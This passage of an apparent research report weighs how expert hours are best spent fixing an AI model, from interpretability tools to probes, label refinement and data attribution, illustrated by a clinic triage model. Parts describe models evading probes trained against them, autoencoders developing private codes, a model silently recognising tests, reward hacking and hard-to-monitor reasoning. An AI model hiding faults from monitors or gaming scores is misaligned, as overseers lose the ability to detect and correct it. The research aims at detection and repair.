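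The planted faults may also make these comparisons misleading. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that damaged their general abilities less. The logit lens had added almost nothing in the original test, but it tended to become more useful on the models whose abilities had improved most. *Would this change your answer?* also warns that a tool's benefit on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones.

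### Internal activity in plain language

A newer tool gives the expert sentences to read instead of features. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one model describes another model's internal activity in words, and a third model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Engineers train the describing and reconstructing models together, without labels, to make the reconstruction accurate. The physician would find a sentence about a patient's age much easier to judge than a list of texts that activate a feature.

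Bazzani and Mossing tested whether these descriptions can reveal knowledge that a model hasn't stated, show that a hint misled it, or expose something it made up (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). They improved the results by using activity from several layers and positions and by reducing false claims. Every test score rose early in training, but longer training lowered some.

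An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In an artificial test where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the paired models developed private codes, in which the describing model used false wording that the reconstruction depended on. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such errors, which is that training never requires a description to rule out a similar but false account. An expert could therefore read a fluent description that identifies the right internal state but gets the detail that matters wrong. Engineers would need to test the description by changing the patient's age and checking whether the recommendation changes.

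### Where a fact is and where to change it

Even if an expert identifies a fault correctly, the place where engineers find it may not be the best place to repair it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They located each fact with *causal tracing*:

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded its internal activity and the probability of "Seattle", which was 92.3%.
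2. They scrambled the model's representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability fell to 0.1%.
3. They ran the scrambled prompt again, but restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers.
4. They measured how much of the lost probability came back.

tracing effect = (probability after restoring − scrambled probability) / (original probability − scrambled probability)

If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 50%, the effect would be (50 − 0.1) / (92.3 − 0.1) = 0.54. A high value suggests that those layers carry the fact.

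Hase and colleagues then edited the parameters of one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in that answer's probability:

edit success = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Across 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. At the layer engineers normally edit, success was slightly lower for facts with a stronger tracing effect. Average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so engineers could overwrite a fact in layers that didn't seem to hold it.

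Hase and colleagues found a closer relationship when they matched the task to the tracing test by requiring the edit to restore the correct answer to a scrambled prompt. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results. These were edits to single facts, and a bias spread through a network may behave differently. SHIFT avoided part of the problem by ranking features according to the estimated effect of switching them off, which was also the planned repair. The clinic's engineers should do the same, and test each candidate repair on data from held-out patients before they ask the physician to explain what the part does.

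### Steering compared with asking

Before changing internal parts, the clinic could add an instruction telling the model how to treat age. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of prompting with fine-tuning and several steering methods, using 500 concepts and two language models with two and nine billion parameters.

One part of the test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text. In the other part, the method had to make the model include the concept in its answers. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the original instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*), and the test combined the scores with a harmonic mean:

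steering score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

If any of the three is zero, the result is zero, so a method gains nothing by forcing a concept into nonsense.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a common low-cost form of fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
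| Difference between average activities | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe, which reads a single direction in the activity, was among the best methods at detection and the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better autoencoder features, detection rose to 0.917 but steering fell to 0.157. A direction that engineers can use to detect a concept is therefore not necessarily a good one to change. The difference between average activities, which is also how software builds a persona vector, steered better than the autoencoder but much worse than a prompt.

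The test required methods to add a concept, while the clinic wants to remove an influence. A model can also fail to follow an instruction about a bias it has learned. Still, writing a prompt takes minutes, so the clinic should have evidence that internal editing works better before it spends 20 hours on set-up.

The weak results for autoencoders came partly from poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to topic tags that people had put on forum posts, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. On the larger of the two models, steering with these features came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA in several cases. Prompting still did better, and they describe steering as controlled damage that makes a model less useful in production. These features were also the best matches from a large collection of tags, so a clinic that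 needs a feature for one particular fault may not find a good one.

There may be no feature that matches the fault for an expert to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real networks could be easier or harder to break down into features than this data.

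Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on labelled examples recognised harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder features did. The probes were nearly perfect, even on new attempts to disguise the harm. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on the new disguises. After this and other negative results, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still expected them to be useful for investigating unexplained failures.

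For the clinic, labelling recommendations may therefore be a better way to build an internal detector than naming features. *AxBench* used 144 labelled examples per concept. The physician could label that many in 12 hours, at five minutes each. But the physician would need to know which recommendations depended on age, so someone would have to suspect the fault first.

### Training on internal readings

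Once engineers have a probe for a fault, they can use its readings to train the model. The clinic could lower the model's reward whenever a probe indicates that a recommendation depends too much on age. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, warned that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The model could learn to produce good readings while keeping the fault.

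*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay that quotes this warning, accepts it but argues that some ways of using a probe's reading do far more damage than others. In the safer version, the reading affects only the reward for a complete answer. Suppose the model writes 200 recommendations, 100 of them biased, and the probe flags 95 of the biased ones and none of the sound ones. Training then reinforces the remaining 105, of which 100 are sound. Because reinforcement learning selects among things the model already does, it should at first reduce the bias much faster than it weakens the probe.

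But the remaining bias is harder to detect. If training eliminated every recommendation resembling the flagged ones, 5 in 105 recommendations would still be biased (4.8% instead of 50%), and the probe would detect none of them. The clinic would need the physician's own judgements to find them.

In the riskier version, engineers add the probe's reading to the loss function and calculate gradients through the probe. A complicated bias may involve many parts of the network, but the probe reads only one direction. The easiest way to lower the loss is to shift the network's activity slightly away from that direction, so the probe stops detecting the bias even though it remains. Goodfire warns that deleting pirate features from training updates can fail in a similar way.

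The essay also mentions running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which it says Goodfire did in its work on false claims. Training can then change the activity the probe reads only by changing the text the copy receives. This protects the probe but makes the method more like output feedback, because the probe could miss a fault that leaves no trace in the text. According to the essay, it would be safer still to separate the part of a system that forms beliefs from the part that learns what to value, so that the reward never directly changes the beliefs being read. The essay says this will probably be difficult with today's language models.

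Commenters on the essay doubt that a good probe is enough. One argues that a model could drift towards forms of the fault that the probe detects only weakly. The same commenter proposes comparing this kind of training with a simpler policy, in which a company tests finished models and discards any that the probe flags:

share of surviving models with a hidden fault = *u* / (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the share of all models with a fault the probe catches, and *u* is the share with a fault it misses. If *c* is 40% and *u* is 10%, discarding the models the probe catches leaves a hidden fault in about 17% of the rest. Training on the probe is the better policy only if it leaves a share below 17%. If training only made the first group's faults undetectable to the probe, the share would be 50%. The essay's author replies that sorting whole models into sound and faulty is the wrong analysis, because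 a real model behaves well at some times and badly at others. The author also concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligent model that works out how to defeat the probe.

Training can also aim to make a model easier to read. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the remedy that held up against private codes was to train the model under study so that simple probes could recover specified facts from its activity. The correct readings came from outside the model, so it couldn't improve its score just by suppressing a warning signal.

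Another commenter would keep the probe's readings out of the reward. Engineers would watch the probe during training and stop when its readings rose. They would then find and correct the training tasks that had rewarded the fault, and restart from a point before the problem appeared. A hidden fault could still develop by chance, but training would never reward the model for hiding it. Because the repair is made in the training tasks, an expert could spend their time judging those tasks instead of working out what a feature means.

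## What the same effort buys when it is spent differently

Most of the experiments so far compare one kind of feedback with random choice or no feedback, so they don't show whether the same hours would have achieved more if spent on another kind. A smaller group of studies fixes the effort or money and varies how people use it, or at least measures both the effort and the result.

### Training the model or repairing its data

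Engineers can use a person's choice between two answers to train the model directly or to replace a poor answer in the training data. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested both uses in a setting where people often make mistakes. They began with models fine-tuned on *demonstrations* (example answers to imitate), many of which were wrong.

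To train directly on the choices, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. Its loss for one comparison is:

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Here σ turns a number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and Δ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the other. A larger setting of β keeps the model closer to its starting point. To bring σ(βΔ) to 73%, training has to multiply the odds by 2.7 if β is 1, but by about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

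Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Engineers split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each half.
2. Each model writes new answers to the questions in the half it hasn't seen, so it can't simply repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. A person compares each new answer with the existing one.
4. Engineers replace the existing answer where the new one wins, up to a limit of about 15% of the data per round.
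5. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the repaired data, and then repeat the process.

The person doesn't have to be right every time. With 1,000 demonstrations, the limit allows 150 replacements. If 105 of these turn a wrong answer into a right one and 45 turn a right answer into a wrong one, the data has a net gain of 60 right answers. The comparisons are still necessary, because the models got worse when the researchers replaced answers without asking anyone.

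In most of the tests, small language models played the part of unreliable people and supervised models with 7 or 70 billion parameters. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics from a 2-billion-parameter one:

| Round | Accuracy with DPO | Accuracy with refinement |
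|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 38.5% |
| 4 | 34.1% | 37.9% |

The effort wasn't quite equal in these simulations, but the difference favoured DPO, which had three comparisons per question to choose from, while refinement had at most one.

A trial with people did give each method the same amount of human effort. Online workers spent one to two minutes writing each of 1,000 demonstrations. Each method then received 1,000 human comparisons in each of two rounds. A comparison took 30 seconds to a minute, so each round took roughly 8 to 17 hours of work per method. Refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter model quickly in both rounds. With DPO, the model improved slowly when β was large, and improved at first and then stalled when β was small. In one case, a worker had described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps.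 Another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

Ye and colleagues think DPO fails because it needs β to be both large and small. If the comparisons are unreliable, β has to be large, or the model learns to satisfy the mistaken judgements. But a model that has learned from bad demonstrations needs to change a lot, and a large β prevents that. Refinement avoids the conflict by starting again from the original model each time.

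If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when the demonstrations are sound and the comparisons are reliable, because DPO then works well and refinement is unnecessary. If only the demonstrations are bad, DPO also helps, but refinement gains more from each comparison. The workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so later rounds may help less. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning with a reward model, which might work better than DPO.

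For the clinic, the physician would compare the urgency recorded for a past patient with the level a model proposes. But if engineers split the records at random, both halves will include the hospital that put older patients first, and both models will probably learn its policy. The proposed level would then match the recorded one, and the physician would have nothing to correct. Engineers might do better to train a model on the other hospitals' records and have it propose levels for the suspect hospital, but Ye and colleagues did not test this split.

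Repairing data can be worthwhile even while people are still labelling it. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) recommends holding back part of a small labelling budget to double-check the examples that the trained model gets wrong. In its tests, this matched or beat the other ways of spending the budget.

### A yes, a correction or an explanation

An expert who finds a bad output can reject it, correct it or explain what is wrong. More detailed feedback takes longer, so it has to teach the model enough to justify the time. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) measured both the time and the effect on the model in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*. They gave 136 people 30 minutes to review up to 100 short video clips with AI-written descriptions, half of which contained errors. Each person used one form of feedback throughout. The researchers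 then fine-tuned two models to judge whether a description was accurate.

| Feedback | Time per judgement | Accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy, Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | Shortest | 80% | 65% |
| Marking the wrong words | Longer | 80% | 57% |
| Correcting the wrong words | Longest | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | Longest | 90% | 75% |

Free text gave the best results, and overall it did not take significantly longer than correcting individual words. But a plain yes or no achieved 80% of free text's improvement with one model and 71% with the other, in much less time. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and brought no extra benefit, perhaps because people disagreed about which words to mark.

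The free-text feedback also got worse as people tired. In the last quarter of the session, they wrote faster and their feedback became less accurate than word-level corrections. This happened within half an hour, so a physician working for 40 hours would probably need short sessions or a simpler form of feedback. But these participants were mostly young adults working for course credit, and a physician with a stake in the result might maintain the quality for longer.

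The model results are weak evidence. The study used only 80 clips for training and 10 for testing. The prompts also included the person's feedback on the clip, so the accuracy partly reflects how well a model can use feedback it is given, while the clinic needs to know how much a model learns that applies to patients nobody has reviewed. Every form of feedback covered the same clips, so the study doesn't show what would happen if people used the time saved by yes-or-no answers to judge more clips.

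Shahriari and colleagues also had a language model turn the shorter feedback into full sentences. Expanding word-level corrections raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, but expanding yes-or-no answers lowered it from 65% to 26%, because the language model had to guess what was wrong. A physician could therefore write "sprain, no urgent signs" and leave an AI to expand it, but a bare "no" would probably give the AI too little information.

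An older experiment tested written feedback on examples that nobody had commented on. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, used a 6-billion-parameter model that wrote short computer programs:

1. They collected programs that failed their tests.
2. People explained in words what was wrong with each one and how to fix it.
3. A second model, trained on 44 examples of such repairs, rewrote the programs using the explanations.
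4. The researchers kept the 78 rewritten programs that passed and fine-tuned the first model on them.

After fine-tuning on the rewritten programs, the model's first attempt at new problems was right 36% of the time, up from 26%. Fine-tuning on human-written repairs gave 33%, and fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions gave 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten programs are easier to learn from because they resemble what the model would write.

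The method takes more work than its small number of training examples suggests. People commented on 128 failed programs to get the 78 successes, and on another 44 to train the second model. Writing an explanation and repairing a program by hand took 27 minutes on average, so doing both for all 172 would take about 77 hours. The method needs human repairs for only 44 of them, so the actual time would be shorter, but it could still exceed the clinic's budget.

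In a second test, on summaries of online posts, a model trained on 5,000 rewritten summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons, against 28.9% for a model trained on summaries by people. Using simple preferences to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 64 summaries, worked better than either. Combining this method with written feedback raised the figure to 50.8%, about level with people. Preferences and explanations therefore seem to give the model partly different information, though picking from 64 summaries takes more computing every time someone uses the model. Today's models can also write much better feedback than those tested, so the advantage of human explanations may have shrunk.

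### Writing answers or comparing them

People can write good answers for the model to imitate instead of comparing its own answers. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between these two kinds of data in more than 1,000 training runs. It assumed at first that both kinds cost the same.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, it was best to spend everything on written answers. As budgets grew, a larger share of comparisons worked better, often three for each written answer. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written, did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters written. Training without any written answers did worse, especially in mathematics, where starting with written answers improved results by 15 to 20% and took less than 10% of the budget. The models needed a few examples of step-by-step working before comparisons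 could help much.

The clinic's 480 judgements fall in the range where written answers did best. The physician should therefore give the correct level of urgency instead of choosing between two recommendations. In triage, this takes hardly any more time. For long answers, the difference in effort between writing and comparing would be larger, and comparisons might be worth more.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, treat a similar choice mathematically. They consider two AI guesses about each case. A person can either say which guess is closer or find out the true answer, which costs ρ times as much:

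ρ × (number of true answers) + (number of comparisons) ≤ budget

Suppose a comparison takes the physician five minutes and following up a patient by telephone takes 30, so ρ is 6. Forty hours would then be enough for 40 follow-ups and 240 comparisons. The paper proves that some true answers are always necessary, since both guesses in a comparison may be wrong, while comparisons are worth adding only if they give enough information for the time they take. The proof is about estimating a statistic, such as an average, rather than training a model, but it gives the clinic a reason to follow up at least a few patients.

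### A few good labels or many weak ones

The physician could also save time by judging each case less carefully. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* tested this kind of choice in 2024. It assigned notional prices of $1 to a correct label and $0.10 to a weak label from a small AI model, and only the ratio matters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones.

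The best labels to buy depended on the budget. Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the budget couldn't cover enough correct ones to teach the model the task. From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture of weak and correct labels worked best. The model learned most of what it could from the weak labels, and the rest of the money was better spent on correct ones. From $1,024, the model could learn nearly everything from correct labels, so weak ones were no longer worth buying.

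The table gives the best results on three tests of common sense, with and without a *few-shot prompt*, which here means putting two solved examples in front of each question:

| Budget | Weak share of labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

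If 90% of the labels are weak, the average label costs 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0.10 = $0.19, so $257 buys about 1,350 labels. About 135 are correct and 1,215 are weak, and each kind takes about half the money. With a $1,025 budget, weak labels take only about $42, though their share of the labels looks substantial.

The few-shot prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points for almost no labelling effort. With the prompt, a $65 budget came close to the accuracy of a $257 budget without it. The prompt's two examples worked even with weak labels, which suggests that they mainly identify the task for the model. Using uncertainty sampling to choose which examples got correct labels added only 2 points at $257, within the variation between runs, and nothing at the other budgets.

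Suppose the clinic's physician can judge a case carefully in five minutes or glance at it for 30 seconds. The ratio is again ten to one, and 40 hours is enough for 480 careful judgements, which is in the range where a mixture of careful and quick judgements worked best. If 90% of the judgements were quick, the physician would make about 250 careful ones in 21 hours and 2,270 quick ones in the other 19. This is a rough guide, because the ranges come from yes-or-no questions. If a quick glance is also more likely to miss the patients whom the model gets wrong, the extra judgements could reinforce the fault.

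A newer study, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from mixing human preference pairs, at an estimated $1.30 each, with AI-generated pairs at one or two cents. The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. AI-generated pairs gave most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human pairs needed about $13,000 to compete on helpfulness, where they did better with two of the three models, and they never caught up on summaries. Spending 95 to 99% of $13,000 on human pairs and the rest on AI-generated ones nearly always gave worse results than using the better source alone.

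The two studies' results may differ because their expensive labels differed in quality. In the earlier study, the expensive labels were correct by design, and the model trained on them last. Banerjee and colleagues mixed both sources in a single run. One widely used set of human preferences did much worse than another, even after cleaning. An AI judge also scored the results, though it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

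Training on a small amount of human data made one model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, but only 20% after training on 230 human pairs. The model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover. A few hundred expert labels worked much better in the Google Ads study, but Krause and Chang warned that this requires raters who agree closely.

Adding more data doesn't make up for poor labels either. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small checked set brought almost no improvement. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on just 290,000 pairs from the checked and filtered collection, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs in total, and software used their judgements to filter tens of millions more.

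The more often a machine is wrong, the more human checking it needs. *ACT as Human* (2025) defines the ideal human budget as the share of machine-made labels that are wrong, since a perfect detector would send people only those. Its detector missed some errors, so models trained on the resulting labels fell slightly short. An extra 10% of human checking nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two. By this measure, the clinic would need at least 1,200 checks to correct a year's age-related errors one by one, which would take 100 hours at five minutes each. With only 40 hours, the physician has to find corrections that also apply to cases not reviewed.

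### Which comparisons exist

No published experiment appears to compare correcting outputs, training data and internal components at equal expert hours. The trial by Ye and colleagues comes closest for outputs and training data, because people made the same number of comparisons for each method. But it doesn't test influence functions, and the people were online workers under time pressure.

The closest comparison for internal parts is much older. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) introduced DUALIST, a tool in which people label both documents and single words, for instance by marking a word as typical of a topic. In later six-minute trials, people who used it to sort science texts had trained significantly better classifiers after about four minutes than people who labelled only documents. A word's weight is the closest thing in such a simple classifier to an internal part that a person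 can judge. Words are far easier to recognise than features in a large network, so the result may not carry over.

| Choice | Closest comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs or training data | Ye and colleagues: equal numbers of human comparisons | Experts, and data chosen by influence functions |
| Outputs or internal parts | Timed trials of labelling words and documents | Large networks, and sessions longer than a few minutes |
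| Training data or internal parts | Adebayo and colleagues: influential images or concept scores | Repair, since people only rated the models |
| All three | None | The whole question |

Other studies address part of this question. Marks and colleagues didn't compare the hours that SHIFT takes with the hours needed to label a balanced training set. *AuditBench* didn't repair the faults, and *AxBench* didn't test whether its methods could correct a fault.

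To test this directly, researchers would give several groups of physicians the same faulty model and the same 40 hours, without telling them what was wrong. One group would judge recommendations, another would read past cases, and another would inspect features. Physician time spent on set-up would count towards the 40 hours. The researchers would test every repaired model on the same unseen patients, including older ones who really were at risk. They would also need to repeat the test with different faults, because wrong labels from one hospital would favour the group reading past cases, while a fault not caused by wrong labels would favour the group inspecting features.

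## How the answer changes as models grow

Most experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, much smaller than today's biggest models. Size can change how long an expert needs to find a fault and how much each repair helps, and the effect depends on whether the expert corrects outputs, training data or internal components.

### Fewer labels, longer judgements

A larger model knows more before it sees any expert labels, so it may need fewer of them. In the Google Ads study, expert labels clearly improved the larger of the two models and barely changed the smaller one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a similar pattern for four reward models of one family, which its developers trained on the same 26 million preference pairs:

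| Parameters | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| 4 billion | 77.8 |
| 8 billion | 79.3 |

These scores don't separate the effect of the labels from that of each model's earlier training. Each increase in size raised the scores by less than the one before, and size mattered less than good labels. The best earlier open reward model had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8, lower than the new model with 1.7 billion.

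Needing fewer labels saves expert time only if each label takes about as long as before. Suppose the clinic replaces its triage model with a larger one that writes a full treatment plan, and the new model needs 120 judgements instead of 480. If the physician spends 30 minutes on each plan, as the physicians in *ProMedical* did on each preference pair, the work takes 60 hours instead of 40. The extra time comes from the harder task, and no study described here measured how model size alone affects judging time. But people tend to give more capable models longer and more specialised work, so judging time will often rise with model size.

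Outputs may also reveal less about how a larger model reached its answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as a growing concern at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A physician looking for any mention of the patient's age could read a model's whole explanation and find nothing wrong, even though age decided the recommendation.

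### Ranking data that nobody can read

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used a public collection of English web text with 365 million passages. At one minute per passage, a person working full time would need about 3,000 years to read it. AI models also supply some of the newer data, which adds material that no person has checked. The Skywork team, for instance, had people check only a small fraction of its 40 million preference pairs.

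Software can rank the passages in a collection of this size. The 2024 study traced facts through all 365 million passages, or 160 billion *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read), for models with up to 8 billion parameters. It stored a compressed gradient for every passage and compared each one with the gradient of the behaviour in question. The computation required grows in proportion to both model size and dataset size, so doubling both roughly quadruples it.

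Other runs have used larger models with far less data. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors, but ranked only 512 passages of 512 tokens each. The web collection is about 600,000 times larger, so the result shows that the calculation fits on a small set of processors, but not that it is practical for a full training set. Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked only a sample of their text to save computing, even though their models were small.

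Checking a ranking by retraining can take much more computation than producing it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how small models learn grammar, the ranking took 190 hours of processor time. Retraining 275 models, most of them to test what the ranking had found, took about 5,700 hours on more powerful processors. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured how much computation tracing takes on a model with 7 billion parameters, but its main retraining tests stopped at 160 million because larger ones required too much computation. Comparing methods is also demanding. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) recorded 2,426 processor-hours for one comparison, a third of them on the group of three methods that includes EK-FAC. An expert working on a very large model will therefore often have to rely on a ranking that nobody has tested by retraining.

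The expert has to read more as the training data grows if the goal is to find every bad example, but not necessarily if the goal is to recognise a pattern. Suppose 1% of the examples are bad, and one in four of the examples that software flags is bad. To see every bad example, the physician would have to read 4,000 of the clinic's 100,000 records, or 14.6 million passages of the web collection, which is far too many to correct one by one. But if the bad examples follow a pattern, a few dozen may be enough to recognise it in either collection, and software can then look for the rest.

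*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues for using attribution to find rules about what makes documents useful or harmful. Such rules can work on new data without another ranking, whereas a ranking of documents applies to one training run. The paper's main example is a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues tried to make language models write less toxic text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

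The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd words in harmless text. After separating these, Coalson and colleagues suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. They chose the tokens using a model with 160 million parameters, and the same choices worked for models with up to a billion. If this holds more widely, an expert could study a small model and engineers could apply the result to a large one, so the expert would not have to read more as models grow.

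However, the larger models learned from the same text, so Matlin and colleagues leave open whether the pattern would help with a new collection. It also might not beat a simple classifier once the effort of finding it is counted. They want researchers to compare such rules with simpler methods using equal total resources, including a fixed allowance for human inspection, but report no experiment of their own. A larger collection probably also contains more kinds of fault. If each kind needs its own few dozen examples, experts will have to read more as the number of kinds grows, and none of these studies measured how fast it grows with the size of the collection.

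### Lasting improvements and faster training

Better data can raise the level a model finally reaches or help it reach the same level sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, call the first effect advancement and the second acceleration. Only advancement continues to matter as developers add more data. Their theory implies that advancement requires a correctable gap between the training data and the *target*, the kind of data on which the model has to do well. Without such a gap, ordinary training already optimizes for the target, and choosing the data more carefully can only save time.

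They tested this by changing how much text a model saw from each of seven sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table compares equal amounts from every source with proportions chosen by an algorithm called TANDEM:

| Training data and target | Perplexity reduction, 160 million parameters | Perplexity reduction, 1.1 billion parameters |
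|---|---|---|
| The same mixture of sources | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| The target source is missing from the training data | 8.95 | 5.31 |
| Small sources run out, so the model sees them repeatedly | 2.58 | 2.29 |

When the mixtures matched, another algorithm led by 3.5 points partway through training, but the lead disappeared by the end. Stopping the experiment early would have suggested a large benefit.

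Wang and colleagues also offer a way to look for a gap before spending anything on better data. Engineers train one ordinary model and compare its loss on the target with its loss on the training data. Since some text is simply harder to predict, they subtract the same difference for a reference model that didn't learn from that training data. In the simplest case:

Δ = |(target loss − training loss) − (target loss − training loss, for the reference model)|

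In a test on mathematics web pages, the best method for selecting training text barely helped when the target was more pages of the same kind: the model's average score was 17.5%, compared with 17.2% when it trained on everything. When the target was worked problems from other collections, the same method raised the score to 31.3%. As the target shifted gradually from the web pages to the worked problems, Δ rose from 0.016 to 0.158, and the gain rose with it. Three selection methods that did not use the target scored below 15% in both cases.

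The clinic's records have a correctable gap. They describe one hospital's policy, while the target is what patients actually need, and collecting more records from that hospital would not close the gap. Correcting the records should therefore have a lasting effect, whereas picking the most informative cases from sound records would help less and less as the dataset grew. The result also suggests using the physician's time to judge a small set of cases that defines the target. But Wang and colleagues only chose or reweighted existing text, without relabeling any, and their larger model was still small by current standards.

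### Letting software read the internals

A physician who spent half an hour on each feature would need 500,000 hours to inspect a million. Estimating which features affect a recommendation shortens the list, but the remaining features still need interpreting. Software can do this, though not yet as well as people. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the gender experiment, Claude often missed connections that human judges saw.

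AI companies have also become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that do this. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

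The translation tools include the natural language autoencoders described earlier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Someone reading only its outputs would have missed this, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, since the autoencoders' descriptions can be false.

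Other software flags a problem instead of writing a description. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games its score instead of doing the task, and probes that detect the signal in real time. With tools like these, the physician could judge a few flagged cases and the descriptions attached to them, without having to name features.

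Some researchers now think large networks are easier to interpret than the field had assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The best-known evidence against interpreting neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image network in which people could interpret almost none of the last layer's neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. With later design improvements and the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret.

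*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of this view with experiments on language models. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to text about a password-cracking program and to text about the Gospels. These topics seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

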